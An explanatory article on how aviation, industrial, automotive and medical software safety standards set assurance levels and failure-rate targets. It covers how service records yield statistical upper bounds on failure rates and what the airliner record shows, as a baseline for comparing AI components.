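# How reliable certified safety-critical software has been in service, and what AI components should be compared with

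## What the safety standards promise about software

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. It helps fly airliners, meters drugs into hospital patients and controls when a car's airbags fire. The companies that write it generally follow published standards, which require more rigorous development the more harm a failure could do. DO-178C covers software in aircraft, and IEC 62304 covers software in medical devices. ISO 26262 covers the electronics and software in cars and is adapted from IEC 61508, the general standard for industry.

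People often associate these standards with a number, most famously one failure in a billion hours, and now use it to judge AI components that take over the same jobs. A fair comparison requires knowing where the number came from and which parts of a system it was meant to cover.

### Faults, failures and rates

A fault is a mistake in a program's requirements, design or code. A failure is an event in which the program does not do what safety or its purpose requires, and a dangerous failure is one that could lead to harm if nothing else intervenes. A fault can remain in a program for decades without causing a failure if the conditions that trigger it never occur.

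In *Safety-Critical Systems*, a public lecture on how regulators certify such systems, Thomas (2017) distinguishes random failures, which come from physical changes such as wear and corrosion, from systematic failures, which are built into the design. Hardware failures are mostly random, but software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. A program that fails once will fail in the same way whenever it is in the same state and receives the same inputs.

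Thomas rejects some engineers' argument that software cannot have a failure rate because nothing about it is random. A deterministic program can still fail unpredictably, because its inputs from the outside world are not deterministic. For example, a fault might cause a failure whenever two particular messages arrive within the same millisecond. Nobody can predict when that will next happen, but over many thousands of hours it will happen with some frequency, which is the failure rate.

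The measured failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, meaning the hours, flights or miles over which the failures were counted. If a fleet logs four million flight hours and a function fails twice, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. For a function that rarely has to act, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, hours are the wrong unit, so engineers use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when it is needed.

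Daniels and Tudor (2022) dispute this in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, using the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. This is a good argument against assuming that failure is equally likely in every hour, but not against the idea of a failure rate, since the fault has a long-run frequency of once every four years. However, a record that contains no leap day shows no sign of the fault, and every copy of the program fails on the same day.

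The distinction between implementation faults and requirements faults also matters a great deal for counting. Suppose a hospital infusion pump must sound an alarm when its reservoir falls to 5 millilitres, and must let a nurse mute the alarm for ten minutes. If the programmer types 0.5 instead of 5, the alarm comes far too late. This is an implementation fault because the code departs from its written requirements, and a test against those requirements would expose it. Now suppose the code meets the requirements exactly. At 75 millilitres an hour, the last 5 millilitres run out in four minutes, so a nurse who mutes the alarm and turns to another patient gets no further warning before the drug stops. This is a requirements fault because the specified mute period is too long, and every test against the requirements will still pass.

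### How aviation grades its software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies complete aircraft and engines rather than software on its own, because many hazards arise from unexpected interactions among supposedly separate systems (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). The manufacturer considers what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped working, worked wrongly or did something unintended. These outcomes are called failure conditions, and they have five grades of severity: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no effect.

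Those grades determine the software levels. Software whose failure could lead to a catastrophic condition is Level A, and the levels run down through B, C and D to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. A program's level also depends on its role in the system's design. For example, a designer may be able to replace a Level A system with a Level C system plus a simple Level A monitor that shuts it off when it malfunctions.

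The developer then has to meet a list of objectives. Rushby counts 66 at Level A in DO-178B, the 1992 edition, 65 at Level B, 57 at Level C and 28 at Level D. DO-178C later adjusted the counts but kept the pattern. The objectives require plans, reviews, tests, strict version control, and a documented trail from every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. People outside the development team must do some of the checks, and more of them at higher levels. The additional objective at Level A is a demanding form of test coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a branching decision can change the outcome by itself.

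Checking all this takes more staff than the FAA has, so much of the oversight falls to Designated Engineering Representatives, whom the FAA approves but the companies employ. Rushby concedes that this can look like a conflict of interest, but he also reports the arguments that an insider knows the system better than a visiting inspector could and that the arrangement puts far more people on the task. The representatives follow a project throughout and hold formal reviews at set stages.

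The law sets the required safety outcome but leaves the method open. The binding text is section 25.1309, a federal regulation on system safety that the FAA last amended in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). DO-178C is one way to satisfy the regulations for software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as acceptable and not mandatory, but a company that uses it must follow it in all applicable respects.

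### Where one in a billion comes from

The regulation states in words, without hourly rates, how rare each grade of failure condition must be. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may be able to cause one. The hourly rates appear in the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance without the force of law. It defines an "extremely improbable" condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operational life of all airplanes of one type. For applicants who calculate probabilities, the circular gives an average of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The corresponding figures are 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions, 10⁻⁵ for major ones and 10⁻³ for minor ones.

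Rushby gives two derivations of the strictest figure. The first starts from the life of a fleet:

- 100 aircraft × 3,000 hours a year × 33 years ≈ 10⁷ flight hours.
- 10 systems on each aircraft × 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions in each system = 100 conditions.
- If none of the 100 should occur in 10⁷ hours, each has a budget of about 1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The other route, which is the historical one, starts from accidents. Before software took over much of the work, airliners had a serious accident about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Dividing this among the same 100 conditions again gives 10⁻⁹ for each. According to the FAA, the British Civil Aviation Authority reasoned this way from its work on Concorde in the 1960s, and the figure passed from British requirements into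 the first American circular in 1982.

Neither derivation is very solid. Both use the round number of 100 catastrophic conditions, which the British authority assumed because it found analysing every hazard and adding up the probabilities impractical. The fleet in the first calculation is also tiny by present standards; Rushby notes that recent types have production runs in the thousands and fly more hours. With 5,000 aircraft, the same calculation gives about 5 × 10⁸ fleet hours. If each of the 100 conditions had a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, one would expect about 50 catastrophic events in the life of the type, which is inconsistent with "not anticipated to occur". The accident-based derivation holds up better, because a rate per hour does not depend on the size of the fleet, but it starts from the safety record of an earlier generation of aircraft.

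The FAA says the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". A design that meets 10⁻⁹ by calculation still fails to comply if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur. The FAA also allows leeway in the arithmetic. For the strictest categories, a result within a factor of three of the target can count as being on the order of the target. The FAA has kept the number since the 1970s because its use, together with fail-safe design and engineering judgment, has been associated with acceptable safety in service.

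### The general industrial standard

IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems across industry, such as the shutdown system of a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and each corresponds to a band of failure rates. For a function that works continuously, SIL 4 means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Each lower level allows ten times more, so SIL 1 means between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. For a function that acts only occasionally, the bands are probabilities of failure on demand, which are between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ at SIL 4 and between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ at SIL 1.

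These bands apply to a whole safety function, which includes the sensor, the computer with its software, and the valve or switch that acts. For the software, the SIL mainly determines how rigorous the development must be. The developer specifies the safety requirements, plans the validation, designs and tests the modules, integrates them with the hardware and controls later changes, using techniques chosen from tables according to the level. The current draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), lists these steps in this order and ends with a functional safety assessment.

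IEC 61508 comes closer than the other standards to setting a reliability figure for software. Daniels and Tudor, who think this is a mistake, point out that it highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software. An optional annex lists how many hours or demands existing software must have completed without failure to qualify for each level.

Independent firms such as Germany's TÜV organisations often carry out the assessment, according to the consultancy Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), and people in the trade sometimes call the result safety certification. The standard has no general legal force. The European Union has not harmonised it under any directive, so conformity does not by itself create a presumption that a product meets EU law. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the project record for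 IEC (2026). Its changes include a clarification on artificial intelligence in the scope and a clearer distinction between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component has achieved, which engineers have long confused.

### Cars

ISO 26262 grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest, the reverse of aviation's order. The manufacturer rates each hazard on three scales: how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could keep control. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists the 36 possible combinations of ratings. Half get no ASIL, and only the worst rating on all three scales gets a D. Unintended airbag deployment is typically rated D, loss of the brake lights B, and loss of the rear lights on both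 sides A.

The level depends partly on whether the driver can correct the failure. A failure that an alert driver could easily correct may have a low level today but a much higher one once automation takes over the driving and nobody is watching the road. Lohn also describes how designers can meet an ASIL D requirement by splitting it between two ASIL B components, as long as the components are sufficiently independent.

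The developer's duties for software resemble those in aviation. They include writing safety requirements, designing the architecture and units, and reviewing and testing the software. The standard's tables recommend stronger methods as the ASIL rises. The manufacturer and its suppliers arrange the checking themselves. At ASIL D the assessor must be independent of the department responsible for the product, but can work for the same company. No US federal rule requires ISO 26262, and American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. European authorities approve vehicle types before sale, and that approval is also for the vehicle.

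The hardware part of ISO 26262 suggests limits on the rate of random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint or a dead transistor. The limits are 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL C and B, with none for ASIL A. The software part sets no rate at any level.

### Medical devices

Under IEC 62304, software is Class C if its failure could contribute to death or serious injury, Class B if it could contribute to a lesser injury, and Class A if it would pose no unacceptable risk after safeguards outside the software are taken into account. Every class requires planning, written requirements, testing of the whole software system and a process for handling problems after release. Class B adds a documented architecture and tests of individual units and their integration, and Class C further adds a detailed design for each unit.

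The standard does not use failure rates, because nobody can calculate the probability of software failure in advance. When a manufacturer assigns the class, it must assume that this probability is 1 and consider only the consequences of a failure.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the device as a whole. Federal law requires makers of devices that run on software to control and validate their designs. The FDA also reviews the documentation for most moderate- and high-risk devices before sale, and it asks for more where a software flaw could cause death or serious injury. The FDA does not require IEC 62304 but recognises it, and a manufacturer can cite conformity in its submission. In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies, which national governments designate, review riskier devices.

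### Which numbers apply to software

| Regime | Assurance levels | Rates in the standard or its guidance | What the rates cover | Rate required of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: section 25.1309 and DO-178C | A (highest) to E | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic conditions, 10⁻⁷ hazardous, 10⁻⁵ major, 10⁻³ minor | Failure conditions of the aircraft | None |
| Industry: IEC 61508 | SIL 4 (highest) to SIL 1 | 10⁻⁹–10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour at SIL 4, up to 10⁻⁶–10⁻⁵ at SIL 1 | The complete safety function | No separate rate; an optional annex links levels to failure-free service |
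| Cars: ISO 26262 | ASIL D (highest) to A | 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D, 10⁻⁷ at C and B | Random hardware failures | None |
| Medical devices: IEC 62304 | Class C (highest) to A | None | Not applicable | None |

Another widely circulated table lists the software levels of DO-178 with a failure rate beside each, starting with 10⁻⁹ at Level A. Rushby's slides for *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* include such a list. So does Lohn, who sets aviation's Level A at 10⁻⁹ per hour beside the automotive Level D at 10⁻⁸ and compares image classifiers with these rates. Readers who copy the table tend to omit the caveats that came with it. Rushby lists the rates to ask what could possibly connect them to the standard's objectives, and Lohn warns that treating the levels as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice.

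The table is wrong because it combines two separate requirements. For a catastrophic failure condition, engineers use the figure of 10⁻⁹ when they calculate the odds of hardware breaking, and Level A when they decide how carefully to develop the software. The figure of 10⁻⁹ does not follow from Level A. According to DO-178C, as quoted by Daniels and Tudor, developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The FAA took the same view in 1988, when it explained in *System Design and Analysis* that the document's methods did not directly apply to software, because no one could feasibly assess how many errors remained after testing, or of what kinds.

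The objective counts also suggest that the levels do not correspond to failure rates. Level A requires one more objective than Level B and some more independent checking. If the levels did correspond to failure rates, these additions would have to make software a hundred times more reliable, and nobody has shown that they do.

The aviation rule still covers software. The FAA defines a failure condition to include the effects of development errors, so a software fault that could bring down an aircraft must still be extremely improbable in the ordinary sense of the words. The manufacturer argues that it is from the quality of the development work, without calculating a failure rate. It is reasonable to ask afterwards whether the software did as well as 10⁻⁹, but no regulator required it to meet that figure.

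That leaves the puzzle Rushby calls a conundrum: why should more evidence of correctness make failures rarer? He adopts an answer from earlier work by the reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Call software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. More checking cannot tell anyone how often a flawed program will fail, but it can raise the odds that the program is perfect. In simplified form, for a single demand on the software:

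P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software has faults, so they set that probability to 1 and rely on heavy testing to show that the faults are unlikely to cause a failure. Aviation regulators assume that faulty software will fail, so their whole safety case depends on the probability that the software has no dangerous faults.

DO-178C's objectives test whether the code matches its requirements, but perfection in this sense depends on what the requirements should have been. The infusion pump that stays silent for ten minutes, as specified, therefore has correct but imperfect software.

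## Turning service records into a failure rate

An analyst has to choose a definition of failure before looking at any records. A failure could be a departure from the written requirements, or it could be an alarm that a patient needed and did not get. An infusion pump that stays silent for ten minutes may have failed under one definition but not the other.

Next, the analyst finds every event that fits the definition, adds up the exposure, and checks that the software and its use stayed the same. The analyst then calculates the failure rate and its upper bound, which is the highest rate still consistent with the record. The calculation takes a minute, but the earlier steps can take months, and most of the mistakes happen in them.

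### Counting failures and exposure

Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), three engineers at the avionics maker Thales, advised the FAA in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* to sort failures by root cause. If the software correctly carried out a bad system requirement, they exclude the event from the software's reliability figure. That makes sense for judging the programmers' work, but for a baseline, the analyst should keep the excluded events in a second tally, because passengers and patients face both kinds of failure.

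The definition must also specify whether to count failures that could not have hurt anyone. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) discusses a chemical reactor whose temperature sensor briefly sends a false high reading. If the software should have opened a relief valve in response and did not, it failed, even though the reactor was never too hot. Under IEC 61508's definitions, this failure counts against the reliability of the safety function but not against "software safety integrity", which covers only dangerous failures. An estimate of how often the valve will stay shut when the reactor really is too hot should include it.

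Ladkin and Littlewood then require that every failure be detected, including any hidden by another failure. If a pump's battery dies just as its alarm software hangs, the log may record only the battery failure.

Exposure has to be measured for the specific function being assessed. Flight hours are convenient because airlines already record them, but some software runs for only a small part of a flight. Mutuel and colleagues recommend using each function's own running time where possible. If a backup mode runs for one hour in every thousand, four million flight hours include only 4,000 hours of its operation, so a record without failures is much weaker evidence of its reliability than if it had run for all four million.

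Those hours must also come from the same software doing the same job. For a prediction, Ladkin and Littlewood want the distribution of inputs in future use to be identical to the one in the record, not just similar. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal work, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. A customer unaware of this mode could choose the program for its failure-free record and install it where that combination sometimes occurs. In another case they describe, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

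### From a count to an upper bound

The simplest model assumes that failures occur independently and at a constant average rate, λ. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The probability of seeing no failures in T hours is then

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. To find the upper bound, the analyst picks a small probability α and asks which rate would produce a clean record with exactly that probability:

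upper bound = −ln(α) / T

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the bound is 3.0/T. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and the bound is 4.6/T. If a fleet logs four million flight hours and a function never fails, the measured rate is zero, but the upper bound is 3.0 ÷ 4,000,000 = 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence and about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 99%.

If the record contains k failures, the bound comes from the chi-squared distribution, which any spreadsheet can calculate:

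upper bound = χ²(1−α; 2k+2) / 2T

The numerator is the value that a chi-squared variable with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom is below with probability 1 − α. Suppose the function fails twice in the same four million hours, a measured rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. For six degrees of freedom at 95%, the chi-squared value is 12.59, so the upper bound is 12.59 ÷ 8,000,000, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly three times the measured rate. With k = 0, the formula gives the same answer as the simpler one.

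| Failures in the record | Upper bound at 95% | Upper bound at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/T | 4.6/T |
| 1 | 4.7/T | 6.6/T |
| 2 | 6.3/T | 8.4/T |
| 5 | 10.5/T | 13.1/T |
| 10 | 17.0/T | 20.1/T |

The gap between the measured rate and the bound narrows as failures accumulate. With ten failures, the 95% bound is only 1.7 times the measured rate.

A 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a record this good would occur at most one time in twenty. It is often misread as the chance that the true rate lies below the bound. For functions that act on demand, the number of demands replaces T, and the result is a probability of failure on demand.

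The optional annex of IEC 61508 that links integrity levels to failure-free service uses the zero-failure formula. For SIL 4 it uses the strict end of the band, 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which gives 4.6 ÷ 10⁻⁹, or 4.6 billion hours of failure-free service.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% | Failure-free hours at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |
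| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |

The last entry differs from the table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce, which gives 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. That figure must be a misprint, because it is less than the 3 × 10⁶ hours required at 95%, and higher confidence requires more hours.

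*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives another version of the table, requiring only 4.6 × 10⁸ hours for SIL 4 at 99% confidence. It uses the lenient end of the band, 10⁻⁸, which is enough to show that a function falls within SIL 4 or better. A claim that a product "has the hours for SIL 3" could therefore rest on either of two figures that differ by a factor of ten.

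### What testing can demonstrate

A single copy of a program would have to run for about 525,000 years to log 4.6 billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined ways to avoid such long tests and found none that helped. Their example was a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy until it first failed would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

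Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system spends most of its time waiting for input. A program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it could get through the required number of inputs in 16 days. But flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second and already use much of their computer's capacity, so running their tests faster would save little time.

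Developers usually test a program, fix what fails and test again. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the improvement, so the failures found during testing also count as evidence. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on each input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

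Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves so much more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In a command and control system they examined, total testing time was 22 times the expected interval between failures by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th.

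They also approach the problem from a different direction, with Bayesian statistics, which combine the test results with what the assessor believed beforehand. For an assessor who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, the chance that a program with t₀ failure-free hours behind it will survive another t hours is

P(survival) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. An assessor needs a billion hours without failure to give it an even chance of surviving another billion. The assessor can claim higher reliability only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable, and then the claim rests mostly on that belief, with very little support from the test.

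A good development process could in principle justify such a belief, and certification standards rely on this idea. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that it can justify a strong enough belief. If a method has succeeded in all n projects that used it, and the assessor again starts from ignorance, the probability of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. For most methods, nobody had established that the earlier products met their targets.

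Engineers usually conclude from these papers that testing can in practice demonstrate failure rates no lower than about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per hour. The figures in Littlewood (2000), *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, show where that range comes from. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate requires ten times as many failure-free hours. At 99% confidence, demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000 hours, which ten copies could log in just over six months. A rate of 10⁻⁵ takes about 460,000 hours, or fifty copies running for a little over a year.

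This limit concerns what anyone can know before a product enters service. The software may be much more reliable than the tests can show, and Littlewood notes that some systems have proved extremely reliable in use. He and Strigini also thought the 10⁻⁹ target was reasonable, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years.

Airline fleets accumulate far more hours than any laboratory, but a single aircraft type still accumulates too few to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet logs 15 million hours annually. After 20 years without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 10⁻⁸ per hour. Reaching 10⁻⁹ would take 200 failure-free years. Pooling several aircraft types reduces the time needed, but the result is an average over different programs.

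### The dispute over the method

All of this arithmetic treats software failures as random events, and Daniels and Tudor deny that this is usually justified. Ladkin and Littlewood defend the assumption under strict conditions, arguing, as Thomas does, that a deterministic program receives unpredictable inputs. For functions that act on demand, the model is a Bernoulli process, a series of trials like coin tosses, each with the same chance of failure whatever happened before.

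Daniels and Tudor first object that programs can keep data from one run to the next. They imagine a program with a 16-bit counter that goes up by one at each run and returns to zero after 65,535, causing a wrong output. The program works 65,535 times and is then certain to fail. An analyst who applied the zero-failure formula just before the failure would conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of failure was below about 1 in 20,000.

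Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these runs were not Bernoulli trials, because each one depended on those before it. A proper trial starts from a known state, usually with the memory reset. He is right about the mathematics, and some important systems can meet this condition. The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, for example, can return to its initial state after every demand. Some information can also be kept between runs without making them depend on each other. A program that detects a rapid rise in temperature has to store recent readings, but those readings need not affect how it handles the next emergency.

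The objection is much stronger for software that runs for days without a restart. Daniels and Tudor say that a million copies running for an hour each are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. Ladkin considers the two the same in the respects that matter, but that holds only if every trial starts afresh. If the counter goes up once a second, it will overflow after about 18 hours. A million one-hour runs would then produce a million hours without a failure, but every copy left running past the overflow would fail. An analyst should therefore check how long the programs in the record ran between restarts, as well as their total hours.

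Their second objection is that the environment changes, and their example is the program that mishandles 29 February. Ladkin answers that the date is an input to this program, so the recorded experience includes no future dates, and no competent analyst would claim confidence about them. This is correct, but it helps only if the analyst knows that the program uses the date. Ladkin describes a ship's radar that stopped working when experimenters jammed GPS. The manufacturer said that the radar did not use GPS, and only the component suppliers could identify the small part that did.

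Daniels and Tudor also point out that faults cluster. In one numerical library, typically 80% of the components had no known defects, so finding a defect in a component suggests that it contains more. Ladkin does not see what this has to do with the model, and he is right for a program that nobody changes, since the overall failure rate is the same wherever the faults are. Clustering matters when someone repairs a fault and wants to continue the same service record, because the repaired component is then the part of the program most likely to contain another fault.

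The two sides disagree less in practice than their language suggests. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock with no stored state, and Ladkin agrees with them that nobody can simply take a number from the IEC table and apply it. In his 2015 paper, he considers a company with logs of 10⁸ failure-free hours for an operating system that it wants to use for a SIL 3 function. That is more than twice the hours his own table requires at 99% confidence, yet he concludes that a valid evaluation looks close to infeasible. He says the future inputs would have to match the recorded ones exactly, and the exact sequence of inputs between switching on and shutting down has probably never occurred twice.

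This last demand is stricter than it needs to be. An opinion poll can be accurate even if none of the people polled vote, as long as they fairly represent those who do. The mix of conditions that produces the inputs does have to stay the same, and even that is difficult to show when an operating system moves from one product to another. It is easier to show when assessing how the same product has performed so far in the same job.

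Giving up on statistics also has a drawback, because it can mean replacing software that has an excellent record with software that has almost none. Ladkin describes a company whose industrial sensors have run for decades without a software failure. Because the company wrote the software before the current IEC 61508 existed, the standard nominally requires it to write new software for new safety applications.

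### How records mislead

The formulas assume that the record is complete, but service records seldom are. Mutuel and colleagues list reasons why problems never reach the database: the product entered use before anyone had set up a reporting procedure, the form was hard to fill in, the staff lacked training, or their company did not like to admit defects. Priorities also differ, since an airline wants its aircraft flying again quickly, while the manufacturer wants to know exactly what went wrong.

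If staff report each failure independently with probability r, under-reporting raises the upper bound on the failure rate by a factor of 1/r. Four million hours with no reported failures gives a 95% upper bound of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour if reporting is complete, but 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ if staff report only one failure in ten. Analysts rarely know r, and it probably varies with severity, since investigators look into a crash but staff may not even note a display that freezes for two seconds.

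According to Mutuel and colleagues, airlines also sometimes report an event without the flight hours that go with it. The analyst then has to estimate the hours from aircraft deliveries or typical use. If the estimate is 50% too high, the calculated failure rate will be a third too low.

Repair shops close many reports of suspected faults as "no fault found" because the returned unit works when a technician tests it. This is a particular problem for software, because a program that failed on an unusual combination of inputs will pass any test that lacks that combination. Thales's engineers describe other ways evidence gets lost. To save time, shops may replace a whole set of components without establishing which one failed, and they may not keep the old parts. When a fault cannot be reproduced, a software error can end up in the same category as a hardware fault or an upset caused by radiation.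 Excluding all these unconfirmed reports understates the software's failure rate, and counting them all as software failures overstates it, so it is better to calculate the rate both ways and give the range.

A manufacturer may advertise ten years of service for a product whose current version has been in use for only eight months. Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free time since the last fix, because a repair can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much worse that fault might be. Daniels and Tudor allow an exception if someone can justify why the change does not invalidate the earlier data. Restarting the count is right for a claim about one version. For a claim about the product across all its versions, the analyst can count all the hours but must also count all the failures, including those since fixed.

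Finally, the person filing a report may blame the operator for a software failure. If the nurse mutes the pump's alarm and the drug runs out, the hospital may record that the nurse failed to check the reservoir. A search of the database for software failures will miss the event. The failures missed this way will mostly be requirements faults, which leave a person to handle the situation. To find them, an analyst has to read the accounts of what happened, including those filed under human error.

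### Why certifiers rarely accept service history

Aviation's software standard has long allowed manufacturers to offer service history instead of meeting some of its objectives. This would be useful for a program that has worked well elsewhere but lacks the required paperwork. In *Software Service History Report*, a study for the FAA, Ferrell and Ferrell (2002) found that this seemingly simple idea had proved "extremely problematic" in practice. Nobody had settled how to measure past performance or how to show that it was relevant to the new use. A standards committee had discussed setting minimum periods of service based on how critical the software was, but could not agree on any. The proposed figures came from software reliability theory, which some did not regard as a mature field.

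Little had changed fourteen years later, when Mutuel and colleagues drew up decision charts for applying the existing guidance. The charts contain questions about the product's connections, settings, data exchanges and the quality of its problem reports. Even a small difference between the old and new installations requires more analysis. For example, if the old installation used a device's backup input and the new one will use the main input, the applicant has to show that the change does not cause different software functions to run. Most routes through the charts end with the applicant discarding the service history.

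The study found that certification projects were considering service experience only for electronic hardware at Level D, the lowest level with any safety effect, and not for software at all. The study therefore had no data on software service history. The authors attribute this to a lack of agreement about when a reliability model fits the data well enough to use for prediction. They also found that data collection had to be designed into the product from the start, because maintenance records rarely contain what a certifier needs.

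They proposed a simpler scheme, which the industry had not adopted. It would require more than a million flight hours for Level A credit, 10,000 for Level B, 100 for Level C and one for Level D. It would also require a description of the system's behaviour, with more detail at higher levels. By the zero-failure formula, a million hours without a failure gives a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 3,000 times the 10⁻⁹ that the FAA associates with catastrophic failure conditions. The bound exceeds the target by the same factor at the other three levels, so most of the confidence would have to come from the description of the system rather than its service record.

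## Measuring the record of airliner software

Airliners are the best place to measure how certified software performs, because they fly so much and governments investigate nearly every serious accident. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the world's 30,660 large Western-built jets flew 78.3 million hours and made 33.1 million departures in 2025. They had 36 accidents, three of them fatal. Six of the 36 were hull losses, meaning the airplane was beyond repair or not worth repairing. Since 1959, such jets have flown 1,969 million hours and had 1,047 hull losses.

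The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), gives higher figures for 2025: 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights. It counts 394 deaths on board, compared with Boeing's 67. Most of the difference comes from the crash of Air India Flight 171, which Boeing left out because the cause was still undetermined in April 2026. Boeing omits all accidents with undetermined causes, so none of them can count against software in its figures. It also omits hostile acts and jets built in China or the former Soviet Union.

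Boeing's summary also has no category for software. It uses an industry scheme with headings such as bird strikes, icing, loss of control and failures of components other than engines. Two Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, after the same software function pushed their noses down. Boeing's regional tables put the Ethiopian crash under component failure and, by process of elimination, the Indonesian crash under loss of control. Finding out what part software played requires reading the investigation reports.

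### The hull-loss finding

Dewi Daniels, an avionics software engineer, gave the best-known summary of those reports in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014). He wrote that nobody had attributed a hull loss in passenger service to software failure, a result he found "comforting and surprising". In 2022, Daniels and Tudor stated more precisely that nobody had attributed a hull loss in passenger service to software developed under DO-178B or DO-178C failing to implement its requirements correctly.

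The 737 MAX crashes happened between the two papers. The second paper's wording allows for them because the software on those airplanes did what its requirements specified. The finding also leaves out test flights, cargo flights, military flights, and any airplane that went out of control, injured people and then landed. It depends on investigators recognising software faults. Neither paper lists the accidents checked, although a single counterexample would refute the finding.

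The six hull losses in Boeing's figures for 2025, the most recent full year available as of December 2026, involved a cabin fire, a collision with an Army helicopter, an airplane that overturned on landing, another that veered off the runway, an engine that came off a wing, and a failed landing gear. None has been attributed to a software implementation fault, so the finding still holds for accidents with a known cause. If investigators attributed even one hull loss to such a fault, the upper bound calculated below would rise by a little more than half.

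### The bound for the whole fleet

Nobody publishes the number of hours airliners have flown with DO-178B software, but it is possible to estimate a range.

The upper estimate includes all flying since the standard appeared in December 1992. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) puts the world's jet traffic at about 50 million hours a year. Allowing for lighter traffic in the 1990s and heavier traffic now, the total over 33 years is roughly 1.5 billion hours. This is too high, because many of those airplanes carried software written under earlier editions of the standard.

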